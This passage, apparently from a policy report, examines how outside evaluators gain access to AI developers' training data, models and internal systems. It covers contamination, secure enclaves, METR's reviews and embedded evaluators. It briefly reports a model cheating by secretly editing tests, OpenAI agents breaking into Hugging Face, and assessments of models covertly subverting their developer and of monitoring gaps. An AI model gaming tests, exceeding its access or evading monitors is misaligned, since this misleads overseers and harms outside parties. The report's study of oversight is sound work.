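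A small evaluator can avoid much of the expense by working entirely on the developer's systems. The developer may then see every query, and Hurel and colleagues recommend that it review query patterns for signs of copying. A developer that has seen the tests could train its next model to pass them. Privacy-preserving tools could in principle protect both sides' secrets, but Charnock and colleagues say they still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to run. A government institute or non-profit could also run one secure facility for many small evaluators, if developers trusted it to hold their models.

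## Access to training data, documentation and methods

An evaluator with full access to a model's weights may still not know what data the model was trained on. Inspecting that data can settle questions that testing the finished model can't, such as whether the data included the test questions.

### What training data can reveal

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly. The evaluator then searches the training data and finds 40 of the questions there, all of which the model answered correctly. On the 60 questions it had not seen, the model got 40 right, or 67%. That is usually a better estimate than 80% of how the model would do on new questions, but it is less certain. With only 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 77%. If the 40 leaked questions were harder than the rest, 67% is also too high.

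Researchers call this problem contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of it in roughly half of 31 models. In a test of ability, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. It can also distort a test of safeguards by making the model look safer than it is, because a model that was trained to refuse the exact requests in the test may still comply with slightly different ones.

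Outsiders can look for statistical traces of contamination in a model's responses. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied two such methods to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta and got signals that were "suggestive rather than definitive", which could not be checked without the full training data. Detecting contamination is much easier with the data. *AssetForge* (2026), which presents a system for training business software agents, ran five detectors over its own two complete training files of 6,000 records each. The detectors looked for matches ranging from exact copies to text with similar meaning, and found no overlap with 600 public test tasks. But those files covered only the fine-tuning, and the data used to build the original models is vastly larger.

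Knowing what a model was trained on can also change how evaluators interpret a result. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that people have posted collections of TikZ animals online, which the model may have seen.

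Evaluators could also use the training data to check for hazardous material. If a model fails a virology test but its training data included the relevant papers, better prompting or some fine-tuning could probably recover the knowledge. Someone would have to supply that knowledge to a model that wasn't trained on the papers. For child abuse images, where running the test can be a crime, an evaluator could compare digital fingerprints of the training files with those of known illegal images, without generating or viewing any images.

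If a developer says it filtered such material out, an evaluator with samples from before and after the filter can measure how much the filter missed. The evaluator still has to test the model, because filtering may not make the model safe, as the experiment that removed 94% of children's images showed.

Finally, training records can show what behaviour the developer rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a grader for programming tasks checks only that the tests pass, a model that secretly edits the tests gets full marks. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on its tasks, but an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether training taught it to. The grader's code and a sample of high-scoring attempts might show whether it did. OpenAI has offered training records to the assessors it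 signed in November 2026.

### Four kinds of material

Developers can share much less than the whole dataset, and what they share determines which of these questions an evaluator can answer.

| What the evaluator gets | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The data itself | Open-ended searching, including for problems nobody expected | Huge, and the riskiest thing to share |
| A searchable index or a random sample | An index finds particular items; a sample shows the general make-up | An index can miss reworded copies; a sample misses rare material |
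| Written documentation | Sources, filters and the aims of training | The evaluator has to believe it |
| The developer's test methods and results | Finding flaws in how the developer reached its conclusions | The evaluator may be unable to repeat the tests |

Bucknall and colleagues note that a system that only answers whether a given item is in the training data could help identify copyright violations, but probably isn't enough for a thorough search for harmful content, because the evaluator would have to know which items to ask about.

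Giving evaluators a random sample avoids that problem, but the sample can miss rare documents. If one document in 100,000 explains how to make a weapon, a dataset of a billion documents contains 10,000 of them. An evaluator who reads 10,000 documents at random has a 90% chance of seeing none, and would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An automated classifier could search for them, but the evaluator would then need to know what share it misses.

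### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI had to assume that someone would try to remove the safeguards from gpt-oss-120b once its weights could be downloaded. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how the company imitated such an attacker before the release. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then checked whether it reached the "High" capability level in its safety framework. The company asked outside groups to review these methods rather than repeat the experiments, and METR (2025) published an account of its review in October.

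The reviewers first received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts of the resulting tests. The draft's preliminary results came from a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk, proposed better or additional tests, and would take at most 14 business days to carry out.

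METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a model's score on ProtocolQA could matter a great deal. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. METR also wanted the fine-tuning data to resemble ProtocolQA more closely, so OpenAI added laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted deliberate errors.

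That second recommendation shows why methods are worth reviewing. Fine-tuning on poorly chosen material would understate the worst case, and an evaluator who saw only the final scores could not tell.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight and described one other, an urgent recommendation, as partially addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model has High capability. OpenAI first replied that it makes the decision through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

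OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability even after the fine-tuning. METR could improve the measurements behind that conclusion but couldn't compare them with the threshold, because it had never seen it. METR also did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI's threat model covered only attackers with limited resources, so it excluded a well-funded biology company that retrained the model.

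Reviewers who don't run the experiments can miss bugs in the code, and they depend on the developer to show them unfavorable results. Changes between an early draft and the published paper can give clues to what the developer dropped. But OpenAI treats drafts as confidential and had METR remove a reference to such differences.

Even so, this takes few resources and produces informed criticism of work that few outsiders could reproduce. METR now does it regularly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them.

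### How little developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. On average, companies earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15% for describing its basic properties, such as its size and the languages it contains. The 15% was the lowest average in the index, and eight of the 13 companies earned no points for those properties. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure capabilities. In the example above, the public would see the 80% but could not work out the 67%.

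The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of that fall reflects harder criteria, since 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which explains each score, gave OpenAI one of the 12 points for data acquisition, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI had written that its data pipeline included "rigorous filtering" and that it used safety classifiers to help keep out material such as sexual content involving minors. The scorers gave no credit for either statement because they found no substantive information about the processing. They included a hypothetical answer that would have earned a point, which listed six processing steps in order, including removing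 test questions from the training data.

IBM earned every point for data on the index. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that secrecy is largely a choice, since companies in the same market behave differently. This is partly convincing, but IBM said its model cost about $10 million in total, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by helping rivals copy it. The index also measures only public disclosure, so a company could score zero and still show an evaluator its data in confidence, although OpenAI disclosed no outside party with that kind of access.

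### Why developers keep the data private

Copyright litigation gives developers a reason not to disclose their training data, because a list of sources identifies potential plaintiffs. Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion in 2025. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers in the consolidated litigation against OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026. Bucknall and colleagues point out that opacity can protect a developer from copyright liability. Avoiding liability is a poor reason, from the public's point of view, to refuse a safety evaluator access, but company lawyers may take it more seriously than any other. An evaluator who has searched the data could also become a witness.

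Personal data is a better reason to withhold training data. Training sets contain people's posts and sometimes their conversations with a chatbot, and European law requires a developer to have a legal basis for sharing them. Removing names is a helpful but imperfect safeguard. In January 2026 a US court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. The logs were records of use rather than training data, but they raised much the same privacy problem.

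Developers also license data from publishers and online platforms, and a contract may forbid them to show it to anyone else. Only IBM named its licensed sources in the transparency index. New licences could let evaluators inspect the data confidentially with little downside for the publisher, but the developer may have to ask permission under existing ones.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. The mixture of sources and the rules for filtering them affect how good a model is, and examples written or ranked by people are expensive to produce. A rival could use a detailed description of either without seeing the data.

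Training data is hard to share even when the developer has no secrets, because there is so much of it. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 57,000 years to finish a training set of 10 trillion tokens (roughly 7.5 trillion words). In practice the evaluator has to search the data with software, on computers close to where the developer stores it. The developer will usually have built the search tools too, so the evaluator can find only what those tools cover.

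### Inspection under court order

Copyright plaintiffs have had more access to OpenAI's training data than any safety evaluator is publicly known to have had. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of Sarah Silverman and other authors inspect the data, which Futurism described as a first for any outside party. They had to work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. TechStory reported that visitors could not bring phones or computers and could not copy training data into their notes. OpenAI staff would supervise the transfer of the notes at the end of each day. A federal magistrate judge adopted the agreed protocol that autumn, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

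OpenAI gave lawyers and experts for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines on which to search for the newspapers' articles in its training data. The lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of November 2024, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in New York Times Copyright Lawsuit*. On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. The newspapers thought it was an accident. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so it could not be used to trace where the articles had gone. OpenAI disputed the newspapers' account.

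The newspapers now say the problem was much more serious than one accident. In July 2026 they asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, alleging that for two years it had misrepresented how well it could search its training data and logs. They rely on a recent deposition of an OpenAI employee (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). These are one side's claims, but a voluntary evaluator would struggle even to make them, because it can't question an employee under oath and a developer that dislikes its questions can end the engagement.

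Evaluators also can't inspect training data that the developer has already deleted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about deleting material obtained from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated books. An evaluator who wants to examine training data after an incident would need the developer to have promised beforehand to keep it.

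These cases weaken the claim that trade secrets make inspection impossible. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a court order that required OpenAI to produce a dataset but let it keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of public filings. A safety evaluator could work under similar confidentiality terms.

But litigation is a slow way to evaluate a model. The *Times* sued in December 2023 and was still fighting over access two and a half years later, by which time OpenAI had replaced its models several times. The plaintiffs also had a fairly simple question, whether their own works were in the data, while an evaluator looking for hazardous biology would need to search more widely. And because the newspapers' programs were on machines that OpenAI's engineers could erase, they had little technical protection against OpenAI looking at their searches. With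 the same setup, an evaluator could reveal to the developer what it was testing for.

### Answering a query without revealing the data or the test

Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep from the other and R the information it needs from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

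P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. In a contamination check, the evaluator needs to search the developer's private training data. The developer wants to know what the evaluator is running on that data, which could expose the evaluator's private test questions.

Bucknall and colleagues compare a leaked test to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which some of the company's cars detected the official test and reduced their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need to cheat deliberately, since test questions can get into the next model's training data by accident.

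One solution is to run the comparison in a secure enclave, which encrypts its working memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. A contamination check might then work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that compares test questions with training text and reports which questions it found.
2. One side starts the enclave. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of all the software running on it, and each side checks that this matches the agreed program.
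3. The developer sends in the training data and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The program gives the evaluator a yes or no for each question, and the enclave then shuts down and erases everything.

In the earlier example, the evaluator would learn which 40 questions were in the data and could calculate the 67%, without showing the developer the questions or seeing the rest of the data. The two sides would need to limit the number of queries, because someone who can make millions of yes-or-no queries can reconstruct much of the data. Both sides also have to be able to specify the check in advance, which rules out much of the open-ended searching that makes raw data so useful.

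The programs often contain secrets too. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if the enclave can confirm that those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.

#### What has worked at real scale

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried a small version of this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing anything confidential.

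In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their prompts. One evaluator, the AI auditing research institute AVERI, used prompts on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts on content harmful in Singapore's context.

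The technology adds less than 5% computing overhead. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle. They also describe several weaknesses in the pilot. AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Google's services signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running. An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against its user, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. The test ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many.

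This pilot protected the model and the test but didn't involve training data. It still helps with contamination, because a model can't have memorised questions the evaluator kept private. But it doesn't show whether a filter worked or what training rewarded.

Outsiders have studied other private data in a similar way. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a project that used OpenMined's software to study viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenMined design required the data owner to read and approve the audit code, which protects the developer much better than the evaluator.

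#### Is it the right data?

Even an enclave that works perfectly can search only the data the developer loads into it. A developer could leave out embarrassing files, and the evaluator would then get accurate results for an incomplete dataset.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that the developer keep a record of the training run, including the data, code and saved checkpoints, so that an auditor can check whether that data produced the model. This requires few changes to training, but the auditor sees everything. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) avoids this disclosure by using zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer proves that it trained the model on a particular hidden dataset, then answers questions about that dataset with further proofs. The drawback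 for the evaluator is that the developer can see the whole audit, as Bucknall and colleagues note.

The other difficulty is that proving an entire training run remains "prohibitively expensive" for models of the kind behind today's chatbots, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method instead proves how a finished model performs on sequences the auditor chooses. Proving the main operations for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, which is fast enough to be useful, but the proof does not cover the training data. Developers could also train models inside enclaves and use the chips to attest to the data, although *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, warns of substantial overhead for data-heavy training.

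A neutral intermediary could compare the training data with the test without new technology. It would see both and tell each side only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues think developers may resist giving up that much control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. It could at least inspect the training records and ask staff about missing files.

Keeping evaluation methods secret from the developer can also make an evaluation less effective. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give much of that help by telling evaluators more about the model. They think greater independence may justify the time evaluators might spend rediscovering things the developer already knows.

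## Evaluators working inside AI companies: access, redaction and the right to publish

A developer that sends files to an outside evaluator chooses which files to send. An evaluator working in the developer's office can ask the staff whether anything is missing. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both brought evaluators inside, but each kept some power to redact what the evaluators published.

### Why companies invited evaluators in

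Most earlier evaluators tested a model from outside by sending it requests before its release. Charnock and colleagues argue that this misses the risks of a developer's own use of AI. Developers let AI agents write code, run experiments and help train later models, often with fewer restrictions than the public version. How much harm such an agent could do depends partly on which systems it can reach and whether anyone reads the alerts when it misbehaves, and an evaluator can't learn either from a copy of the model.

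In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which showed how expensive this gap could be. The company later wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", as Charnock and colleagues report.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote publicly that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on September 12 by pledging to do the same, according to Mowshowitz. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

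Working on site can also protect the developer's secrets. An evaluator in the developer's office doesn't need a login that thieves could steal over the internet, as they stole METR's key in March. The evaluator can also use a company laptop that logs activity and blocks copying. Charnock and colleagues see this as a way to allow deeper access at lower risk, but concede that it makes other leaks more likely, because visitors overhear conversations and staff tell them things they would not put in a document.

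If evaluators discover that their host company's monitoring failed, its reputation suffers, while a competitor with worse monitoring and no evaluators looks fine. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage companies from taking part or lead them to give evaluators less access.

### What employee-like access means

Employee-level access is a vague term unless the employee's role is specified, because a receptionist and a head of security have different access. Charnock and colleagues define it as the access held by staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or by senior alignment researchers. They divide this access into systems, people and documents. An evaluator might test the live monitoring system, interview the engineers who built it, attend meetings, and read internal chat channels, incident reports and board minutes.

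These sources are most useful in combination. Suppose a company states in its written policy that it monitors every AI agent, but an engineer mentions an exception. The evaluator can then run a harmless agent through the live system to check whether the exception exists. An evaluator who had only the policy would have had to take it on trust. In METR's first exercise of this kind, at Anthropic in March, one finding depended on details of the company's infrastructure, and METR called the problem "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know those details.

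An evaluator with employee-like access gets only the permissions the task requires. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer also provide any further information the evaluator requests, or give a specific reason for refusing. This puts the burden of justification on the developer, whereas under an ordinary contract the evaluator has to argue for each extra file.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to this. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. OpenAI's arrangement is narrower, giving assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

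### The engagements compared

| Engagement | Staff and time | What they could examine | Who set the questions | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the systems that monitor and secure internal agents | A one-off pilot with a narrow scope | Anthropic got the full report; METR published a shorter account |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | The incident set the scope; evaluators could ask for more data | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
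| METR at Anthropic, August 12 to October 29 | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Staff interviews, internal data, a private Risk Report | One question: how much AI was speeding up research | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 15 | Six people, ongoing | Nearly what Anthropic's risk team can see | METR carries out its own risk assessments | No veto over METR's conclusions |
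| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Four agreed claims | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions |

In the very small March pilot, METR gave Anthropic its full 26-page report, but only some of METR's own staff could read even a redacted version. These limits protected Anthropic's secrets but also meant that few of the evaluator's colleagues could check the work.

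The summer investigation had a much larger task and very little time. Its evaluators had planned two days at OpenAI, but the company agreed to further visits so they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier drafts of their report. Reading the message board alone would have taken one person about 42 eight-hour days at one message per second. The evaluators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 in credits.

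According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators also couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. This access was enough to reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but it was a poor basis for ruling out something worse in the missing part. OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts when the evaluators asked, which they might never have known to do if they had received one set of files by email.

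OpenAI allowed a longer visit in the autumn. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to METR, which listed the results on October 22.

The November agreements provide for more working time than any of the earlier engagements. If all six of Apollo's people work full time for four months, they will put in about 104 person-weeks, compared with three for the March pilot and 27.5 for METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic. However, OpenAI limits what Apollo can open.

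#### Who decides what to look for

Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company ("subversion"). The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence could disprove any of them, which makes them a much better starting point than a general invitation to investigate. But Apollo could confirm all four without establishing whether OpenAI's staff respond quickly when a monitor raises an alarm.

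METR has a narrower scope but more freedom within it. OpenAI selected its largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR will search it for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts and decide what to search for. A developer choosing the run could pick one with little misbehaviour, though the largest run is not an obviously convenient choice. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

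Goodfire, by contrast, will use its own software to study the internal activity of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. It will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he's right that an evaluator whose main reader is the developer provides less public accountability, though the work could still make the models safer. Transluce is the fourth assessor. OpenAI says all the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use.

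#### How long evaluators stay

A fixed end date helps both sides plan, but it can discourage evaluators from investigating an unexpected finding in the last week. Monitoring and permissions also change constantly inside an AI company, so a report can be out of date soon after publication. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour a continuous presence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal bank supervisors have a permanent presence at the largest banks.

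One-off visits also let the developer choose the timing, so it may invite evaluators when it expects a good result and put them off when its systems are in poor shape. Unannounced visits would prevent this, but someone has to vet the evaluators and arrange their equipment beforehand, and a visit might interrupt an expensive training run.

To keep long-term evaluators independent, Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review their findings. They also suggest a cooling-off period, like the US rule that bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. A cooling-off period would be harder on a small evaluator than on a bank regulator, because the people qualified for this work have few other places to work.

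### How redaction affects a conclusion

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November 5 assessment of research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

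METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed the redacted information.

The remaining evidence included a measurement that readers can examine. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

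Readers trying to work out which explanation is right can't see the evidence that METR found most useful. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was open about how uncertain this was, but outsiders largely have to trust the guess. The strongest reason to publish the redacted material is that, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different figure.

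Redaction can do more damage if it removes evidence selectively. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and an evaluator finds four equally strong pieces of evidence. Two each double the odds that the model is dangerous, and two each halve them, so together they leave the chance at 50%. If the developer redacts the two worrying pieces, a reader who doesn't know about the redactions will put the chance at 20%. A reader who is told that important evidence is missing has reason not to trust the 20%, but still can't work out that the answer should be 50%.

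Redaction also hurts the evaluator. In the earlier access example, deeper access made a rigorous result worth $400,000 to the evaluator, and the work cost $375,000. If redaction lowers that value to $350,000 because fewer people believe the published result, the evaluator is better off doing a light test.

#### What METR could say anyway

The public still learned things from the November assessment that it would not otherwise have known. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same Risk Report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators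 implied a speedup of 1.97.

The public statement was arguably accurate, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator who saw only the published report could not have found these omissions, and one working under stricter terms might not have been allowed to describe them.

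METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, also publicly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The redaction right evidently didn't stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion.

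#### Redaction compared with a veto

On October 20 METR had published a review of another section of the same Risk Report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but chose not to. Its power to veto still affects how readers should interpret the reviews that are published. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, seven of them favourable, and vetoes two of the three critical ones. Readers would see seven favourable reviews and one critical one, which gives a skewed picture even though nothing in those eight reports is false.

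A right to withdraw from an evaluation has much the same effect as a veto over publication if the company can withdraw quietly. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had the right to withdraw. A developer can protect its secrets with redactions, so it has little need for a veto as well, unless it wants to keep the evaluation's conclusion secret.

Evaluators can also judge the redactions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and saw the text behind all five redactions, each marked with a footnote. It agreed with the labels on most of them, but pointed out that one passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and that the public would have learned little more about the risk.

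This is a good check on a company that might label embarrassing material confidential, but it worked partly because METR thought the missing passages mattered little. In November the missing passages mattered a great deal, and other researchers could not have tested the result even if they had been assured that Anthropic's reasons for redacting were honest. Developers could help by agreeing to release redacted evidence later. Training figures that would help a rival today may be harmless in two years, and other researchers could still use them then to check METR's judgement.

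### What employees tell an evaluator

Under a separate rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week in September. OpenAI can attest to this in its own name, or Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring logs and report what it finds. If OpenAI won't attest and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account.

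There is a reasonable case for this rule. Employees may misremember, know only part of a system, or repeat rumours, so a published report that relied on a casual remark could be unfair to the company and hard to check. A formal attestation is also more useful than an anonymous quotation, because OpenAI would find it difficult to deny later.

OpenAI has the least reason to attest to statements that would embarrass it, so it could confirm every reassuring remark and decline to confirm the worrying ones. Apollo's right to report a refusal discourages this, particularly if OpenAI refuses several times on one subject. But readers would learn far less from "OpenAI declined to attest to information about its monitoring" than from the engineer's account.

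The rule may also make staff more careful about what they tell Apollo. To ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and in a small team that may be enough to identify who mentioned it. Charnock and colleagues value access to employees because employees know about undocumented practices and gaps, and sometimes have concerns they haven't raised with management. The employees who know these things are the most likely to stop talking. Apollo can reduce the problem by using conversations mainly as leads and then finding the evidence in records it has permission to use, provided OpenAI gives it enough of them.

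### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, less than a week after Altman's pledge. More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories lead evaluation organisations, among them Transluce, which OpenAI has since taken on. These signatories have a professional interest in good terms for evaluators, so the letter is partly an opening position in a negotiation.

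The AI Evaluator Forum asks for five things at a minimum:

1. Independence. Evaluators control their own text and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Variety. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
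3. Transparency. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Protection from retaliation. This covers reasonable choices of method as well as unflattering discoveries and conclusions. It includes protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue after a bad report.
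5. Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including the systems, data and offices that senior staff use for similar assessments. The exception is sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

No arrangement yet meets all five.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mostly: no fee, but free usage | No: large commercial relationship | Varies; Goodfire is the hardest case |
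| Variety | Yes, with SecureBio and others | Yes, with METR and others | Four organisations, similar subjects |
| Transparency | Partly: broad redaction right, openly disclosed | No settled rules for reporting in September | Partly: Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
| Protection from retaliation | Good on funding, weaker on access | Could survive losing the contract | Smaller firms have more to lose |
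| Access | Close to that of the risk team | Promised | No: selected resources |

Accenture fails the independence test because it does other business with Anthropic. The signatories don't object to a developer paying an evaluator, so Anthropic's direct payment is not itself a breach.

Anthropic wrote in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, which makes Accenture hard to judge on transparency. Anthropic was candid about this, but it also meant that it had chosen an evaluator and announced an enormous investment before settling what the public would learn.

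Goodfire is a borderline case. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence, and a minority investment by a competitor isn't ownership or control. But a company that one developer has invested in and another has considered buying doesn't easily fit the letter's idea of an evaluator at arm's length from the industry.

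Anthropic has the more varied set of assessors. It works with SecureBio, METR and Accenture, and said in October that it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's four assessors are all highly skilled, but they work on related questions about alignment and safeguards. The letter asks for coverage of a range of priority risks, and a model can be fully aligned with its developer and still be able to help someone make a virus.

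Of the conditions, the November 5 assessment best tests transparency. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the letter's list. But its stated reason, keeping secrets that could help rivals, would still count as protecting intellectual property, so the same redactions might have gone ahead under the Forum's terms. A narrower right would stop a company from removing material that is merely awkward, but the company could still remove most of the evidence if most of it is commercially valuable.

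#### Lawsuits, money and a cancelled badge

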